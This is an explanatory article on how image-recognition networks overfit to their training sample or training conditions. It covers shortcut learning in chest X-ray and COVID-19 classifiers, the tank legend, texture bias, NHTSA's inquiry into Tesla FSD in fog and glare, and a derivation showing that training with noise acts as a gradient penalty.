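# Overfitting in neural vision systems and training with noise as a remedy

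## What overfitting and distribution shift mean

A statistical model overfits when it matches the data used to build it better than it matches other data. Neural networks that recognise images, such as those that read chest X-rays or spot pedestrians for a driving system, can do this in two ways. A network can fit chance details of the particular images it trained on. It can also come to depend on conditions that all those images shared, such as a single make of scanner, and make mistakes when those conditions change. Researchers call such a change a distribution shift. One old remedy is to add random noise to the training images, in the hope that the network will then rely on more robust evidence. Whether this works depends a good deal on which of the two failures it is meant to fix, and the usual way of testing a network detects only the first.

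### Training and testing a classifier

A computer stores an image as a list of numbers. Each image in CIFAR-10, a widely used collection of 60,000 small colour photographs, measures 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, so it is a vector of 3,072 numbers. Each has one of ten labels, such as frog or truck. An image classifier is a function $h$ that takes the vector $x$ and returns a label. In a neural network, the function consists of layers of simple arithmetic, and the result depends on adjustable numbers called weights. Even a small network may have more than a million weights.

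Training searches for weights that give a low loss, which is a number that measures how wrong the network's output is on an image. A common choice of loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the correct label, so a probability of 90% gives a loss of about 0.1 and a probability of 1% gives a loss of about 4.6. The standard training procedure, stochastic gradient descent, takes a handful of training images, calculates which small change to each weight would lower the loss on them, makes those changes, and repeats this with the next handful. After enough passes through the training set, the network usually labels nearly all of it correctly.

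Labelling the training images correctly is of little use by itself, since a lookup table containing every training image and its label would do just as well. The network is useful only if it can label new images, so researchers keep some labelled images out of training (10,000 of the 60,000 in CIFAR-10) and count its mistakes on those.

Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, set out the two quantities involved. The error on a sample $S$ of labelled images is the fraction that $h$ gets wrong:

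$$L_S(h) = \frac{|\{(x,y)\in S : h(x)\neq y\}|}{|S|}$$

The true risk is the probability that $h$ misclassifies a fresh image from the source:

$$L_D(h) = \Pr_{(X,Y)\sim D}\,[\,h(X)\neq Y\,]$$

Here $D$, the distribution, stands for everything that determines how likely each labelled image is to turn up: which patients, which scanner, who wrote the labels. Nobody can compute $L_D$ directly, because nobody has the source itself, only samples from it. A held-out test set gives a good estimate on two conditions. The test images must be independent draws from $D$, and nobody may have used them in building the network. With 10,000 test images the 95% confidence interval is then at most one percentage point either way, as Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) note in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*

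### The sampling gap and the shift gap

Suppose that people now use the network on images from a different source, $D'$. The rise in error from training to use splits into two parts:

$$L_{D'}(h) - L_S(h) = \underbrace{L_D(h) - L_S(h)}_{\text{sampling gap}} + \underbrace{L_{D'}(h) - L_D(h)}_{\text{shift gap}}$$

The middle terms cancel, so this holds for any network and any pair of sources. For example, a network might misclassify 1% of its training images, 5% of held-out images from the same hospital and 20% of images from a new hospital. The total rise is 19 percentage points, of which 4 are the sampling gap and 15 are the shift gap.

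Overfitting to the sample means fitting peculiarities of the particular training examples, which produces the sampling gap: error is higher on new examples from the same source. Overfitting to the training distribution means relying on cues that predict the label under the training conditions but not under other conditions. The resulting error appears in the shift gap. Ten times as many X-rays from the first hospital would probably shrink the 4-point sampling gap but might not reduce the 15-point shift gap at all.

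A standard held-out test set can measure only the sampling gap, because people make it by randomly splitting one collection of images into a training set and a test set. Any regularity in the collection therefore tends to appear in both sets. This includes shortcuts, which are cues that predict the label without being part of what the label means, such as a hospital's marking on an X-ray. A network that relies on the marking will also do well on the held-out images. The 5% is a good estimate of performance at that hospital, and a larger test set would only make the estimate more precise.

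Measuring the shift gap requires a second test set drawn from a different distribution. *The Many Faces of Robustness* (Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues, 2020) did this with Google StreetView pictures of shop fronts, which a network had to sort into 20 types of business. The training set held 200,000 pictures taken in the United States, Canada and Mexico in 2019 with a new camera system. One test set of 10,000 pictures came from the same source. Each of four others changed only the year (2017 or 2018), the camera (an older one) or the country (France). The change of country roughly doubled the error, while the changes of year and camera had much smaller effects. So it makes little sense to call a network, or a feature it uses, robust without naming the change. In what follows, a robust feature is one whose relation to the label holds under a stated kind of change.

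Overfitting is only one possible cause of the shift gap. Pictures from the new source may also be harder for anybody to recognise. If they are easier, the gap comes out negative. Separating the causes is difficult even when the shift is tiny, as two attempts to rebuild famous test sets showed.

In the first study, *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?* (2018), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues assembled about 2,000 new test images. To avoid a distribution shift, they drew the images from the larger collection that CIFAR-10 came from, matched CIFAR-10's keywords and followed its labelling instructions. The accuracy of a ResNet, a widely used type of network, still fell from 93.5% on the old test set to 85.2% on the new one. Such networks usually fit the training set perfectly. If this one did, its error rose from 0% in training to 6.5% on the old test images and 14.8% on the new ones,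 giving a sampling gap of 6.5 points and an apparent shift gap of 8.3. Adding half of the new images to another network's training set hardly changed its accuracy on the other half, which suggests that the old and new images were similar.

The drop could also have come from tuning to the test set. For years, researchers had chosen their designs by the score on the same CIFAR-10 test images, which breaks the condition that nobody uses the test set in building the network. This may have inflated every network's old score, and the inflation would disappear on new images. Recht and colleagues call this part of a drop the adaptivity gap, and they tested for it with a second rebuilt test set, for ImageNet. ImageNet is far larger, with more than 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 object classes by the count in *Deep Convolutional Neural Networks for Computer-Aided Detection* (2016). Accuracy on the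 new ImageNet images was 11 to 14 points lower. If tuning to the old test set were to blame, the newest and most heavily tuned networks should have lost the most. Instead they lost less, and each extra point on the old test set went with about 1.1 points on the new ImageNet set and 1.7 on the new CIFAR-10 set. This suggests that the drop came from a shift in the images, as does the finding that keeping only the easiest of the candidate images almost restored the original ImageNet scores.

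The size of the ImageNet drop is still open to debate. Hendrycks and colleagues cite a later analysis that found statistical biases in how the new set was built and estimated a drop of only 3.6 points after correcting for them. However, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, cite an experiment in which people scored about equally well on the old and new images, so the new images seem to be harder mainly for networks.

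### What a perfect fit does not settle

Textbooks long treated a perfect score on the training set as a warning sign. The reasoning was that real data contain errors and flukes, and a model flexible enough to fit them all no longer captures the underlying pattern. A 2016 experiment made that rule hard to apply to neural networks.

In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) replaced every label in the CIFAR-10 training set with a random one, so that the labels had no relation to the images. A network with about 1.6 million weights still reached 100% accuracy on the training set. On test images it scored 9.78%, about what guessing among ten classes would give. With the true labels, the same network trained in the same way also reached 100% on the training set, but scored 85.75% on test images. The sampling gap was therefore about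 90 points with random labels and 14 with true labels, at identical training error. On ImageNet, a larger network fitted 95.2% of roughly a million random labels.

So large networks can memorise, and a perfect fit to the training data is not enough to show how well they will do on new images. Zhang and colleagues also switched standard forms of regularization on and off. Regularization is any change to training that favours simpler or smoother functions over ones that merely fit the training data. Randomly cropping the training images and penalising large weights together raised test accuracy from 85.75% to 89.05%, a useful gain, but the network did most of its generalising without them. Training with noise is also a form of regularization, and a gain of a few percentage points on images from the same source as the training data would be consistent with this result.

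Later work found that test error can fall again as networks grow beyond the size at which they first fit the training data perfectly. The reason is still unsettled. A popular explanation is that training tends to pick a simple function among the many that fit, but Sterkenburg and colleagues argue that no theorem connects this sort of simplicity with low error on new data. The puzzle concerns the sampling gap, which involves new images from the same source, so solving it might not explain the 15 points at the second hospital.

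### Kinds of noise, and two more test sets

*Stacked Denoising Autoencoders* (Vincent, Larochelle and colleagues, 2010) precisely defines three common ways of corrupting an image. Gaussian noise adds to each pixel value an independent random number from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma$. If pixel values run from 0 to 1 and $\sigma$ is 0.1, about two thirds of them change by less than 0.1. Impulse noise, also called salt-and-pepper noise, picks a fraction $\nu$ of the pixels at random and turns each one black or white with equal probability. Masking deletes a randomly chosen fraction $\nu$ of the image, usually by setting the values to zero. With $\nu$ at 25%, a CIFAR-10 image loses 768 of its 3,072 values. Some versions delete whole patches instead of scattered points.

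Gaussian noise alters the whole image slightly, whereas impulse noise and masking destroy part of it and leave the rest unchanged. Gaussian and impulse noise also occur in real pictures. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) mentions low light as a source of Gaussian noise and bit errors as a source of impulse noise.

The same work introduced ImageNet-C, which applies 15 computed corruptions, including noise, blur and simulated fog, to ImageNet's validation images at five strengths each. ImageNet-R, from Hendrycks and colleagues, contains 30,000 paintings, toys, embroideries and other renditions of objects from 200 ImageNet classes. The original ImageNet instructions asked for photographs only, so the renditions differ markedly from ImageNet's own images. A ResNet-50, a standard network of moderate size, misclassified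 7.9% of ordinary photographs of those 200 classes and 63.9% of the renditions, a shift gap of 56 points.

Taori and colleagues call a distribution shift synthetic if someone made it by altering existing images, and natural if the images are unmodified. By this definition, ImageNet-C is synthetic and ImageNet-R is natural. The difference matters for judging training with noise, because some of ImageNet-C's corruptions closely resemble the noise that engineers add in training, whereas no simple formula turns a photograph of a lighthouse into an embroidery of a lighthouse, as would be needed to imitate ImageNet-R.

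### The claim to test

People can identify a dog half hidden behind a fence, because what makes it recognisable is spread over many pixels. *Extracting and Composing Robust Features with Denoising Autoencoders* (Vincent, Larochelle and colleagues, 2008) argued that a good internal representation should likewise stay almost the same when part of the input is missing, and that a network could learn this property by training with noise that destroys part of its input. The formal setup had a single source for all the data, so the argument alone gave no guarantee about new conditions. Hendrycks and Dietterich went further on testing, expecting progress on ImageNet-C to indicate general robustness because its corruptions are many and varied.

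The argument for training with noise has two steps. The first is that corrupting the training data forces a network to use features that survive the corruption. This nearly follows from the way training works, because if the noise is fresh each time and the network still achieves a low loss, it must be using something in the image that the noise did not destroy. The second step, that such features also survive real changes of camera, place or weather, is much weaker. A hospital's marking on an X-ray, for example, is large and high in contrast, so moderate Gaussian noise leaves it about as legible as the ribs. A network could still learn to rely on the marking and then fail at another hospital. The second step is therefore a conjecture that only experiments under changed conditions can support.

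## How vision systems overfit to their training conditions, and what follows in hospitals and on roads

A hospital's marking on an X-ray can mislead a network only if the network learned to rely on it during training. This reliance is an unintended result of how stochastic gradient descent adjusts the weights, and a network with just two weights is enough to show how it arises.

### How a network learns a shortcut

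Suppose that a hospital's X-rays contain two cues to pneumonia. One is a faint shadow in the lung. The other is a bright marking that, in this collection, appears on the images of all the pneumonia patients and nobody else, perhaps because the ward that treats them has its own machine. Let $y$ be $+1$ for a patient with pneumonia and $-1$ for a patient without it. The shadow gives the network the number $x_1 = y$. The marking gives it $x_2 = 3y$, which is three times as large because the marking stands out more. The network computes $f = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$ and converts the result into a probability of pneumonia, $1/(1+e^{-f})$. The logarithmic loss described earlier then comes out the same for every image:

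$$\ell = \ln(1+e^{-m}), \qquad m = w_1 + 3w_2$$

The loss depends only on the total $m$. A network with $w_1 = 4.6$ and $w_2 = 0$ uses only the lung, while one with $w_1 = 0$ and $w_2 = 1.53$ uses only the marking. Both have $m = 4.6$, so both give the correct label a probability of 99% and have a loss of 0.01. We cannot tell them apart by testing on held-out images from the same hospital either.

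What breaks the tie is the route that training takes. Each step changes a weight in proportion to how steeply the loss falls as that weight grows:

$$-\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial w_1} = \frac{1}{1+e^{m}}, \qquad -\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial w_2} = \frac{3}{1+e^{m}}$$

If both weights start at zero, $w_2$ grows three times as fast as $w_1$. The marking is also three times as large an input as the lung shadow, so it contributes nine times as much to $m$. When $m$ reaches 4.6, the marking supplies 4.14 of it and the shadow 0.46. By then, both slopes have shrunk to a fiftieth of their starting values, and learning has nearly stopped. The network uses the shadow, but with a tenth of the weight it would have needed without the marking.

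At a second hospital, where the marking is unrelated to pneumonia, a patient with pneumonia may well have an X-ray without the marking. The total is then $0.46 - 4.14 = -3.68$, and the network gives pneumonia a probability of 2.5%, so it wrongly predicts no pneumonia with 97.5% confidence.

Contrast is only one of the things that make a feature easier for real networks to learn. Average brightness, or a few letters in a fixed corner, takes less computation to detect than the shape of a lung shadow, so networks tend to learn it sooner. Real labels also contain mistakes, and some pneumonias barely show on an X-ray. A shortcut may then predict the recorded labels better than the lung does, and relying on it would give a lower loss.

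Adding a training image on which the marking pointed the wrong way might help, because its loss would be 3.7, several hundred times that of the others, and it would strongly affect the weights. If Gaussian noise of the same strength is instead added independently to both cues, the most accurate way to combine them is still to weight each in proportion to its size, 1 to 3. In this small example, training with noise therefore leaves the network relying on the marking exactly as much as before.

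### The tank story

The best-known example of a shortcut is a story about tanks that probably never happened. In the usual telling, US Army researchers train a network on 50 photographs of camouflaged tanks among trees and 50 of trees alone. The network then correctly labels another 100 photographs that the researchers had set aside. The Pentagon runs its own photographs through the network, which does no better than chance. All the researchers' tank photographs had been taken on cloudy days and all the others on sunny days, so the network had learned to recognize the weather. In the terms used earlier, the sampling gap was zero and the shift gap was 50 points.

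In *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, Gwern Branwen collected dozens of versions of the tank story and looked for the original. The versions differ on the decade, the army, whose tanks they were and whether the network relied on cloud, shadow or how the film was developed. None leads back to a primary source. They also differ on what went wrong. In some, the network fails on held-out photographs from the same batch, which would be overfitting to the sample, a separate problem that needs a different remedy.

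The tank story probably began with a question from Edward Fredkin, a computer scientist. He recalled in a 2013 email that about fifty years earlier he had attended a talk in Los Angeles on detecting tanks in pictures, and had suggested that the network had only learned to tell bright pictures from dim ones. There is no evidence that anyone showed this to be true. The talk was probably about a real project at Philco-Ford, which Laveen Kanal and a colleague described in a 1964 paper. A 1962 report from that project describes a processing step that removes absolute brightness from the images. The Army then classified the results, so no public rebuttal followed. Branwen thinks that Fredkin's suggestion came to be told as fact, until the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart printed the story in nearly its present form in 1992.

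Branwen also argues that the legend exaggerates the danger. Engineers now routinely vary the brightness and colour of training images at random, and they usually start from a network already trained on a large and varied collection such as ImageNet. If biased collections often ruined systems in use, people would cite real disasters instead of a fiction. Branwen does list some real cases. The machine-learning researcher Thomas Dietterich had students photograph insects of 54 classes in alcohol, one class at a time. The bubbles in the alcohol differed from day to day, and the network learned to classify the images by the bubbles instead of the insects. Dietterich's team discovered this from a saliency map, which highlights the parts of an image that most affect the output. In a public competition to identify fish, networks could predict the species from the boat.

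People found these mistakes before relying on the systems, which fits Branwen's view that ordinary checks catch most of them. But the checks depend on somebody looking at the right thing. A saliency map covered in bubbles is hard to miss, but X-rays from two hospitals can differ in ways that nobody would notice by eye.

### Texture and shape

Shortcuts can arise even when data is collected carefully. In ordinary photographs, an object's outline nearly always appears with its usual surface, as a cat's outline does with cat fur. A network trained on such photographs could use either cue, and its accuracy on similar photographs would not show which one it used.

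Geirhos, Rubisch and colleagues (2019), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, created images in which shape and texture conflicted, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. They made 1,280 of these images, covering 16 everyday categories, using style transfer, a technique that repaints one picture with the surface patterns of another. They used only source pictures that all four tested networks had labelled correctly, so that a wrong answer would reflect the conflict and not a failure to recognise the originals. People saw the same images briefly and chose among the same 16 categories. The full set of experiments included 97 participants and 48,560 trials.

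The score counts only answers that matched either the shape or the texture. People answered with the shape in 95.9% of those cases, and ResNet-50 did so in 22.1%. Among the networks, the older AlexNet had the highest score, at 42.9%, and VGG-16 had the lowest, at 17.2%.

To find out where the preference for texture came from, Geirhos and colleagues ran a second experiment. They repainted the whole ImageNet training set in the styles of randomly chosen paintings, so that texture no longer predicted the label, and trained a new ResNet-50 on the result. The share of decisions based on shape rose to 81%. The network's design had not changed, so the preference must have come mostly from the training images. The new network also generalized better. It had the right label among its top five guesses for 82.6% of ordinary photographs, while the network trained on ordinary photographs did so for only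 16.4% of the repainted ones.

Texture is a borderline case of a shortcut. Unlike a hospital's marking, which is not part of pneumonia, fur is part of a cat, so a network that recognises fur will do well wherever cats have fur. Fur is a poor guide only when lighting, blur or painting changes how the surface looks. The preference for texture is also not a permanent feature of neural networks. In *Scaling Vision Transformers to 22 Billion Parameters*, Dehghani, Djolonga and colleagues (2023) reported 87% shape decisions for a very large model, not far below the figure for people.

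Training with noise is more likely to help with texture than with the marking. Random changes to individual pixels hide fine patterns such as fur well before they hide a large outline, so noise should at least push a network towards the outline, which is the cue people use. But noise only makes texture harder to see, whereas the repainting experiment worked because it broke the link between texture and label.

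### Pneumonia and COVID-19 on X-rays

Two studies of chest X-rays found the same mechanism in systems like those hospitals might use. Both measured performance by AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUC is the probability that the network gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient with the disease than to a randomly chosen one without it, so guessing scores 0.5 and perfect performance scores 1.

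In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia in chest radiographs* (2018), Zech, Badgeley and colleagues collected 158,323 X-rays from three sources: the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and the Indiana University hospitals. They trained networks on images from one or two of the sources, then tested them on images from the same sources and from others. In three of five comparisons, the networks did significantly worse at the outside hospital. A network trained on NIH and Mount Sinai images had an AUC of 0.931 on held-out images from those two sources and 0.815 on images from Indiana.

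The reason lay partly in how common pneumonia was. At Mount Sinai, 34.2% of the X-rays carried a pneumonia label, against 1.2% at the NIH. A network that could tell the two hospitals apart would therefore have a strong clue without looking at the lungs at all, and it is possible to work out how strong. In the pooled collection, about 92% of the pneumonia cases but only 20% of the others came from Mount Sinai. Pick one image of each kind at random. A rule that scores every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image ranks the pair correctly 73% of the time, ranks it wrongly about 2% of the time, and ties when both come from the same hospital. Counting ties as half gives

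$$\text{AUC} \approx 0.73 + \tfrac{1}{2}(0.25) \approx 0.86$$

Zech and colleagues measured 0.861 on their test images for such a rule, which uses only the hospital an image came from. The network's score was not much higher, at 0.931. The rule doesn't help at Indiana, where all the images come from the same system.

Zech and colleagues trained a network to recognise which hospital an X-ray came from, and it correctly identified more than 99.9% of the NIH and Mount Sinai images. Maps of the regions that influenced its answers showed that it relied on, among other things, the metal tokens that technicians place at the edge of the image to mark left and right. The team also chose training images so that pneumonia was much more common at one hospital than at the other. This raised the pneumonia-detection score on new images from the same two hospitals but brought no matching gain on images from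 Indiana. A developer who tested only on images from the original two hospitals would have concluded that the unbalanced training set was better.

The COVID-19 pandemic produced a more extreme case. X-rays of infected patients were scarce in 2020, and developers often trained classifiers on images of infected patients from one source and uninfected patients from another. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2021), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, rebuilt such a classifier. Its AUC was above 0.99 on held-out images from its own sources, but between 0.7 and 0.8 on images from other hospitals. The result was much the same with a second training set, in which both groups of patients came from the same region of Spain, so a shared region was not enough to remove the differences between the two groups of images.

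The team used three methods to find what the networks were relying on. Saliency maps highlighted the lungs, but also text markers, the borders of the image and the position of the patient's shoulders. The team also trained a second kind of network to turn images of uninfected patients into convincing images of infected ones and back. It changed the text markers and borders as well as the lungs, which showed that all three differed systematically between the groups. Finally, the researchers edited the images by hand and found that swapping the text markers between X-rays changed the classifier's output, even though the lungs stayed the same. This last test is the most convincing because the researchers changed one thing and measured the effect, whereas a saliency map shows where a network is sensitive but leaves people to guess why.

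DeGrave and colleagues added a warning about external tests themselves. Sick patients often have their X-rays taken lying in bed, with a portable machine, and this is true in many hospitals. A network that recognises the bed may do fairly well at every one of them. An outside test set exposes only the shortcuts that do not hold there, so a small drop in accuracy is weaker evidence of sound learning than a large drop is of a shortcut. (COVID-19 X-rays have also served as a test of training with noise, which a later section takes up.)

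Whether a cue of this sort is a fault depends on where the classifier is used. Dermatologists tend to lay a ruler beside a mole that worries them, and one skin-cancer classifier was more likely to call a mole malignant if the picture included a ruler. Another gave higher scores to moles circled in purple marker. Branwen points out that the ruler and the ink are informative because they reflect a doctor's concern, and that doctors are unlikely to stop measuring suspicious moles. This is right as long as the classifier gives a second opinion in a clinic where the doctor has already looked at the mole. People who use a phone app without having seen a doctor depend most on the classifier, but their pictures have no ruler, so the cue is missing.

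### Glare, fog and dust on the road

A driving system encounters changing conditions within a single journey. The largest current investigation into how such changes affect driving systems concerns Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD), which steers, brakes and accelerates under a driver's supervision and perceives the road only through cameras. The US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), opened a preliminary evaluation in October 2024 after four reported crashes in sun glare, fog or airborne dust. On 18 March 2026 it upgraded this to an engineering analysis, usually the last step before it closes a case or seeks a recall. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) covers an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles and nine crashes, one fatal, and lists six more recent incidents for analysis.

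NHTSA has narrowed the alleged defect over time. *Information Request ID PE24031-01* (2024), the letter that began the agency's questioning, described a possible failure to detect or respond properly to reduced visibility. The 2026 documents concern FSD's degradation detection system, which is supposed to detect when the cameras can no longer see well enough and warn the driver. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, the system did not detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or gave no alert until immediately before impact. Tesla's records contained further crashes in similar environments, and in each one FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

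Tesla introduced the detection software in 2021, when it began to remove radar from its cars. It started work on an update on 28 June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash of the previous November. According to a second NHTSA document with the same title (2026), which closed the preliminary stage, Tesla concluded that the update might have affected three of the nine crashes. The agency also thinks Tesla may have reported too few crashes because of gaps in its data.

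In July the agency sent Tesla 24 further requests. Several, in NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), relate directly to the quality of the training data. NHTSA asked how many images of fog, glare and dust were in the data for the detection software, with separate counts for training, validation and testing. It also asked how often the software raises false alarms or misses a real problem, and which conditions the system cannot recognise. Another question was why Tesla had changed a warning from red to yellow in 2024 and removed its chime. Tesla had until 12 August to reply, but NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) extended the deadline for eight of the answers to 23 September. After a crash in California in October, Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* described the inquiry as still under way.

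Tesla warns in its manual, under *Full Self-Driving (Supervised) Limitations*, that low light, rain, snow, direct sun and fog can significantly degrade performance. The company classes Full Self-Driving (FSD) as Level 2 automation, which, according to an NHTSA text reproduced in the Center for Auto Safety's *2026 Tesla Model 3*, requires a fully attentive driver at all times. In April 2025, Tesla said that a new "direct photon-counting" capability removes the problem of glare. In a post reproduced in Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions*, its chief executive, Elon Musk, defended the removal of radar, saying that vision had become so good that radar only made the combined signal noisier. In private messages that appear in Electrek's *NHTSA targets Tesla's 'Radar Saves Us' document in FSD crash probe* (2026), Musk accepted that cameras with high-resolution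 radar would be better than cameras alone, but said that no such radar existed, which Electrek's editor disputes.

Tesla's public statements have been less cautious than its manual. NHTSA quotes a post in which Musk wrote that FSD "can operate in all conditions", and asks whether this and 14 other examples imply more capability than the system has. Tesla's technical case is hard to assess from outside. In its *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2024), Tesla asked the agency to keep the marked parts of its first response secret permanently, and NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Follow Up Email of 7/1/2025* (2025) records that a later response has no public version at all. An internal document, "Radar Saves Us", which the agency has asked about by name, is also unpublished, and Electrek guessed its contents from the title.

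The inquiry concerns degraded camera views and late warnings. It does not establish that overfitting caused any of the nine crashes. A network trained on too few foggy scenes could fail this way, but so could a very well-trained network if sun glare obscured the camera's view.

### Missing information and misread information

These two failures need different fixes. Better training may help when the network misreads evidence that is in the image, but it cannot supply evidence that the image never captured.

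The limit has an exact form. For images from a source $D'$, the lowest error that any classifier could reach, however it was trained, is

$$L^{*}_{D'} = 1 - \mathbb{E}\big[\max_y P(y \mid X)\big]$$

Here $P(y \mid X)$ is the true probability of each label given the image. A classifier that always picks the most probable label has error $L^{*}_{D'}$, the lowest any classifier can achieve. Suppose glare turns part of the picture solid white by pushing every pixel there to its maximum value, and a vehicle is behind the white patch in 30% of such cases. If nothing else in the image indicates whether a vehicle is there, the best answer is "no vehicle", which is wrong 30% of the time. Training can reduce only the part of a network's error above $L^{*}_{D'}$.

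Fog can cause a network to misread a usable image, and it can also leave too little information in the image to use. Contrast falls with distance $d$ roughly as $e^{-\beta d}$, where $\beta$ measures the density of the fog, and meteorologists define visibility as the distance at which 5% of the contrast remains. With a visibility of 50 metres, an object 25 metres away keeps about 22% of its contrast. A black car against white fog would then differ from its background by some 57 of the 256 brightness levels in an ordinary image. That difference is large enough to detect, so a network that misses the car has misread the image, and training on real or simulated fog might well fix the error. At 100 metres the same car keeps 0.25% of its contrast, which is less than one brightness level, so an ordinary image would contain practically nothing to learn from.

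Giving the same images to people can show whether a network missed information that was there. Radiologists can find pneumonia on the X-rays from Indiana, so the images contained the evidence and the network misread it. If people fail too, the information may still be there, because a computer may pick up differences too slight for the eye. With video, a system can also use information from earlier frames, since a car that vanishes into glare was often visible two seconds earlier. NHTSA's finding that FSD "lost track of or never detected" vehicles ahead could include some failures where the information was available and others where it was not. The agency has asked for the maximum distances at which FSD detects and classifies objects in clear air, fog, smoke and glare, and the answers might help to separate the two kinds of failure.

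A different input can supply information that the camera image lacks. Radar is little affected by fog, which is why critics of Tesla's decision keep citing it. Musk objects that a poor second sensor can make the combined result worse. This is possible in principle, particularly if the software handles disagreements between sensors badly, but the objection is weakest when the camera provides no useful information. Photon counting, if it works as Tesla describes, would also change the input, because it would recover sensor detail that normal processing loses. Training on the processed images could not recover that detail.

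### Knowing when conditions have changed

Engineers call the conditions for which a driving system is designed and approved its operational design domain. It may specify types of road, speeds, weather and light. The system has to detect from its sensors whether fog is too thick, but fog impairs those same sensors.

With a Level 2 system, the driver has to make this judgement. In its 2024 letter, NHTSA observed that the drivers in the first four crashes may not have known that choosing the operational design domain was their responsibility. Even a driver who knows this needs a timely warning that the cameras are failing. At 108 kilometres an hour, a car covers 30 metres every second. If the driver takes three seconds to notice an alert, look up and react, the car travels 90 metres, and firm braking at 6 metres per second squared takes another 75. The warning therefore has to come at least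 165 metres before the obstacle. If visibility in fog is 50 metres, the system has to recognise the fog itself as the car approaches it, rather than wait until it loses sight of something. This is presumably why NHTSA asked separately for the time from the fog or dust coming into view to its recognition, from recognition to the alert, and from the alert to the point where FSD hands back control.

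An alert also works only if someone notices it. According to Digital Trends, the driver in the October crash in California told investigators that he had been asleep with FSD engaged, but investigators have not confirmed that it was active at impact.

Software that recognises bad conditions is usually a classifier trained on its own data, so it can overfit too. If its examples of dust all come from one desert highway, it may miss dust on a building site. A low detection threshold causes frequent false alarms and needless braking, which drivers learn to ignore or resent, while a high threshold delays warnings. NHTSA has asked Tesla what it changed to reduce false braking in poor visibility, and whether missed detections rose as a result.

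A network's confidence sometimes falls in unfamiliar conditions, but not always. The two-weight network at the second hospital gave a wrong answer with 97.5% confidence because the shortcut it had learned was clearly visible and indicated that answer. People can see fog, but when a hospital replaces a scanner or changes how it labels its X-rays, the images may still look good, and neither the network's confidence nor the radiologist's inspection would reveal that the system has left the conditions in which it was tested.

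## How noise added to training images smooths a network

Changes in conditions are hard to notice, so it would help if a network never learned to depend on cues that fail when conditions change. Adding noise to the training images is one of the easiest ways to attempt this, and theorists understand its effect unusually well. For small amounts of noise, a short derivation shows which cues the noise discourages and why the network can still rely on others, such as the hospital's marking.

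### The procedure

Training with noise adds one step to ordinary training:

1. Pick a training image $x$ with label $y$ at random.
2. Add Gaussian noise $\varepsilon$ with standard deviation $\sigma$ to the image.
3. Keep the label $y$.
4. Calculate the loss on $x+\varepsilon$ and change the weights slightly to lower it.

Each time an image comes up in training, it gets new noise. In *On the Inherent Regularization Effects of Noise Injection During Training*, Dhifallah and Lu (2021) showed why this matters by studying the alternative of making a fixed number of noisy copies in advance. They used a simplified network whose first layer has fixed random weights. In such networks, test error peaks when there are just enough adjustable weights to fit the training data perfectly. The peak came at one adjustable weight per training image without noise and at $\ell$ per image with $\ell$ noisy copies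 of each, so a network with $\ell$ weights per image could fit every copy separately, noise included. As the number of copies grew, the effect of the noise approached that of a fixed penalty on the weights combined with a slight change to the network's arithmetic, and with 180 copies the two were nearly the same.

### From noise to a penalty on sensitivity

Suppose that the network's output $f(x)$ is a single number and the loss is the squared error $(f(x)-y)^2$. If the noise is small, a Taylor expansion gives the output on the noisy image:

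$$f(x+\varepsilon) \approx f(x) + \varepsilon\cdot\nabla f + \tfrac12\,\varepsilon^\top H\varepsilon$$

The gradient $\nabla f$ lists how fast the output changes with each pixel value, and the matrix $H$ holds the second derivatives, which measure how the gradient itself changes. Putting this into the loss and dropping everything smaller than the square of the noise leaves

$$(f(x+\varepsilon)-y)^2 \approx (f-y)^2 + 2(f-y)\,\varepsilon\cdot\nabla f + (\varepsilon\cdot\nabla f)^2 + (f-y)\,\varepsilon^\top H\varepsilon$$

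Now average over the noise. Each $\varepsilon_i$ has mean zero, so the part that contains $\varepsilon$ only once disappears. The noise on different pixels is independent, so products such as $\varepsilon_1\varepsilon_2$ also average to zero, while each $\varepsilon_i^2$ averages to $\sigma^2$. The result is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(f(x+\varepsilon)-y)^2\big] \approx (f-y)^2 + \underbrace{\sigma^2\|\nabla f\|^2}_{\text{gradient penalty}} + \underbrace{\sigma^2(f-y)\nabla^2 f}_{\text{curvature term}}$$

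where $\nabla^2 f$ is the sum of the second derivatives along each pixel value.

For noise of any size, the average squared error equals the squared error of the average output plus the variance of the output. The gradient penalty is this variance. If the gradient has length 10 and $\sigma$ is 0.1, noise typically moves the output by about 1, which adds about 1 to the average loss. The curvature term arises because noise also shifts the average output by $\tfrac12\sigma^2\nabla^2 f$.

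The curvature term is awkward because it can be negative. Bishop (1995), in *Training with Noise is Equivalent to Tikhonov Regularization*, credits an earlier derivation of the expansion to Webb, and adds an argument for ignoring this term. If the network fits every label exactly, $f-y$ is zero and so is the term. With ambiguous images or mistaken labels it cannot fit them all, but it doesn't need to. Under squared loss, the best output for an image is the average label of images like it, and around that average the positive and negative errors cancel. Noise moves the best output away from the average label only by an amount proportional to $\sigma^2$. The curvature term already has a factor of $\sigma^2$, so at the optimum it is of size $\sigma^4$, which is negligible next to the gradient penalty. That leaves

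$$(f-y)^2 + \sigma^2\|\nabla f\|^2$$

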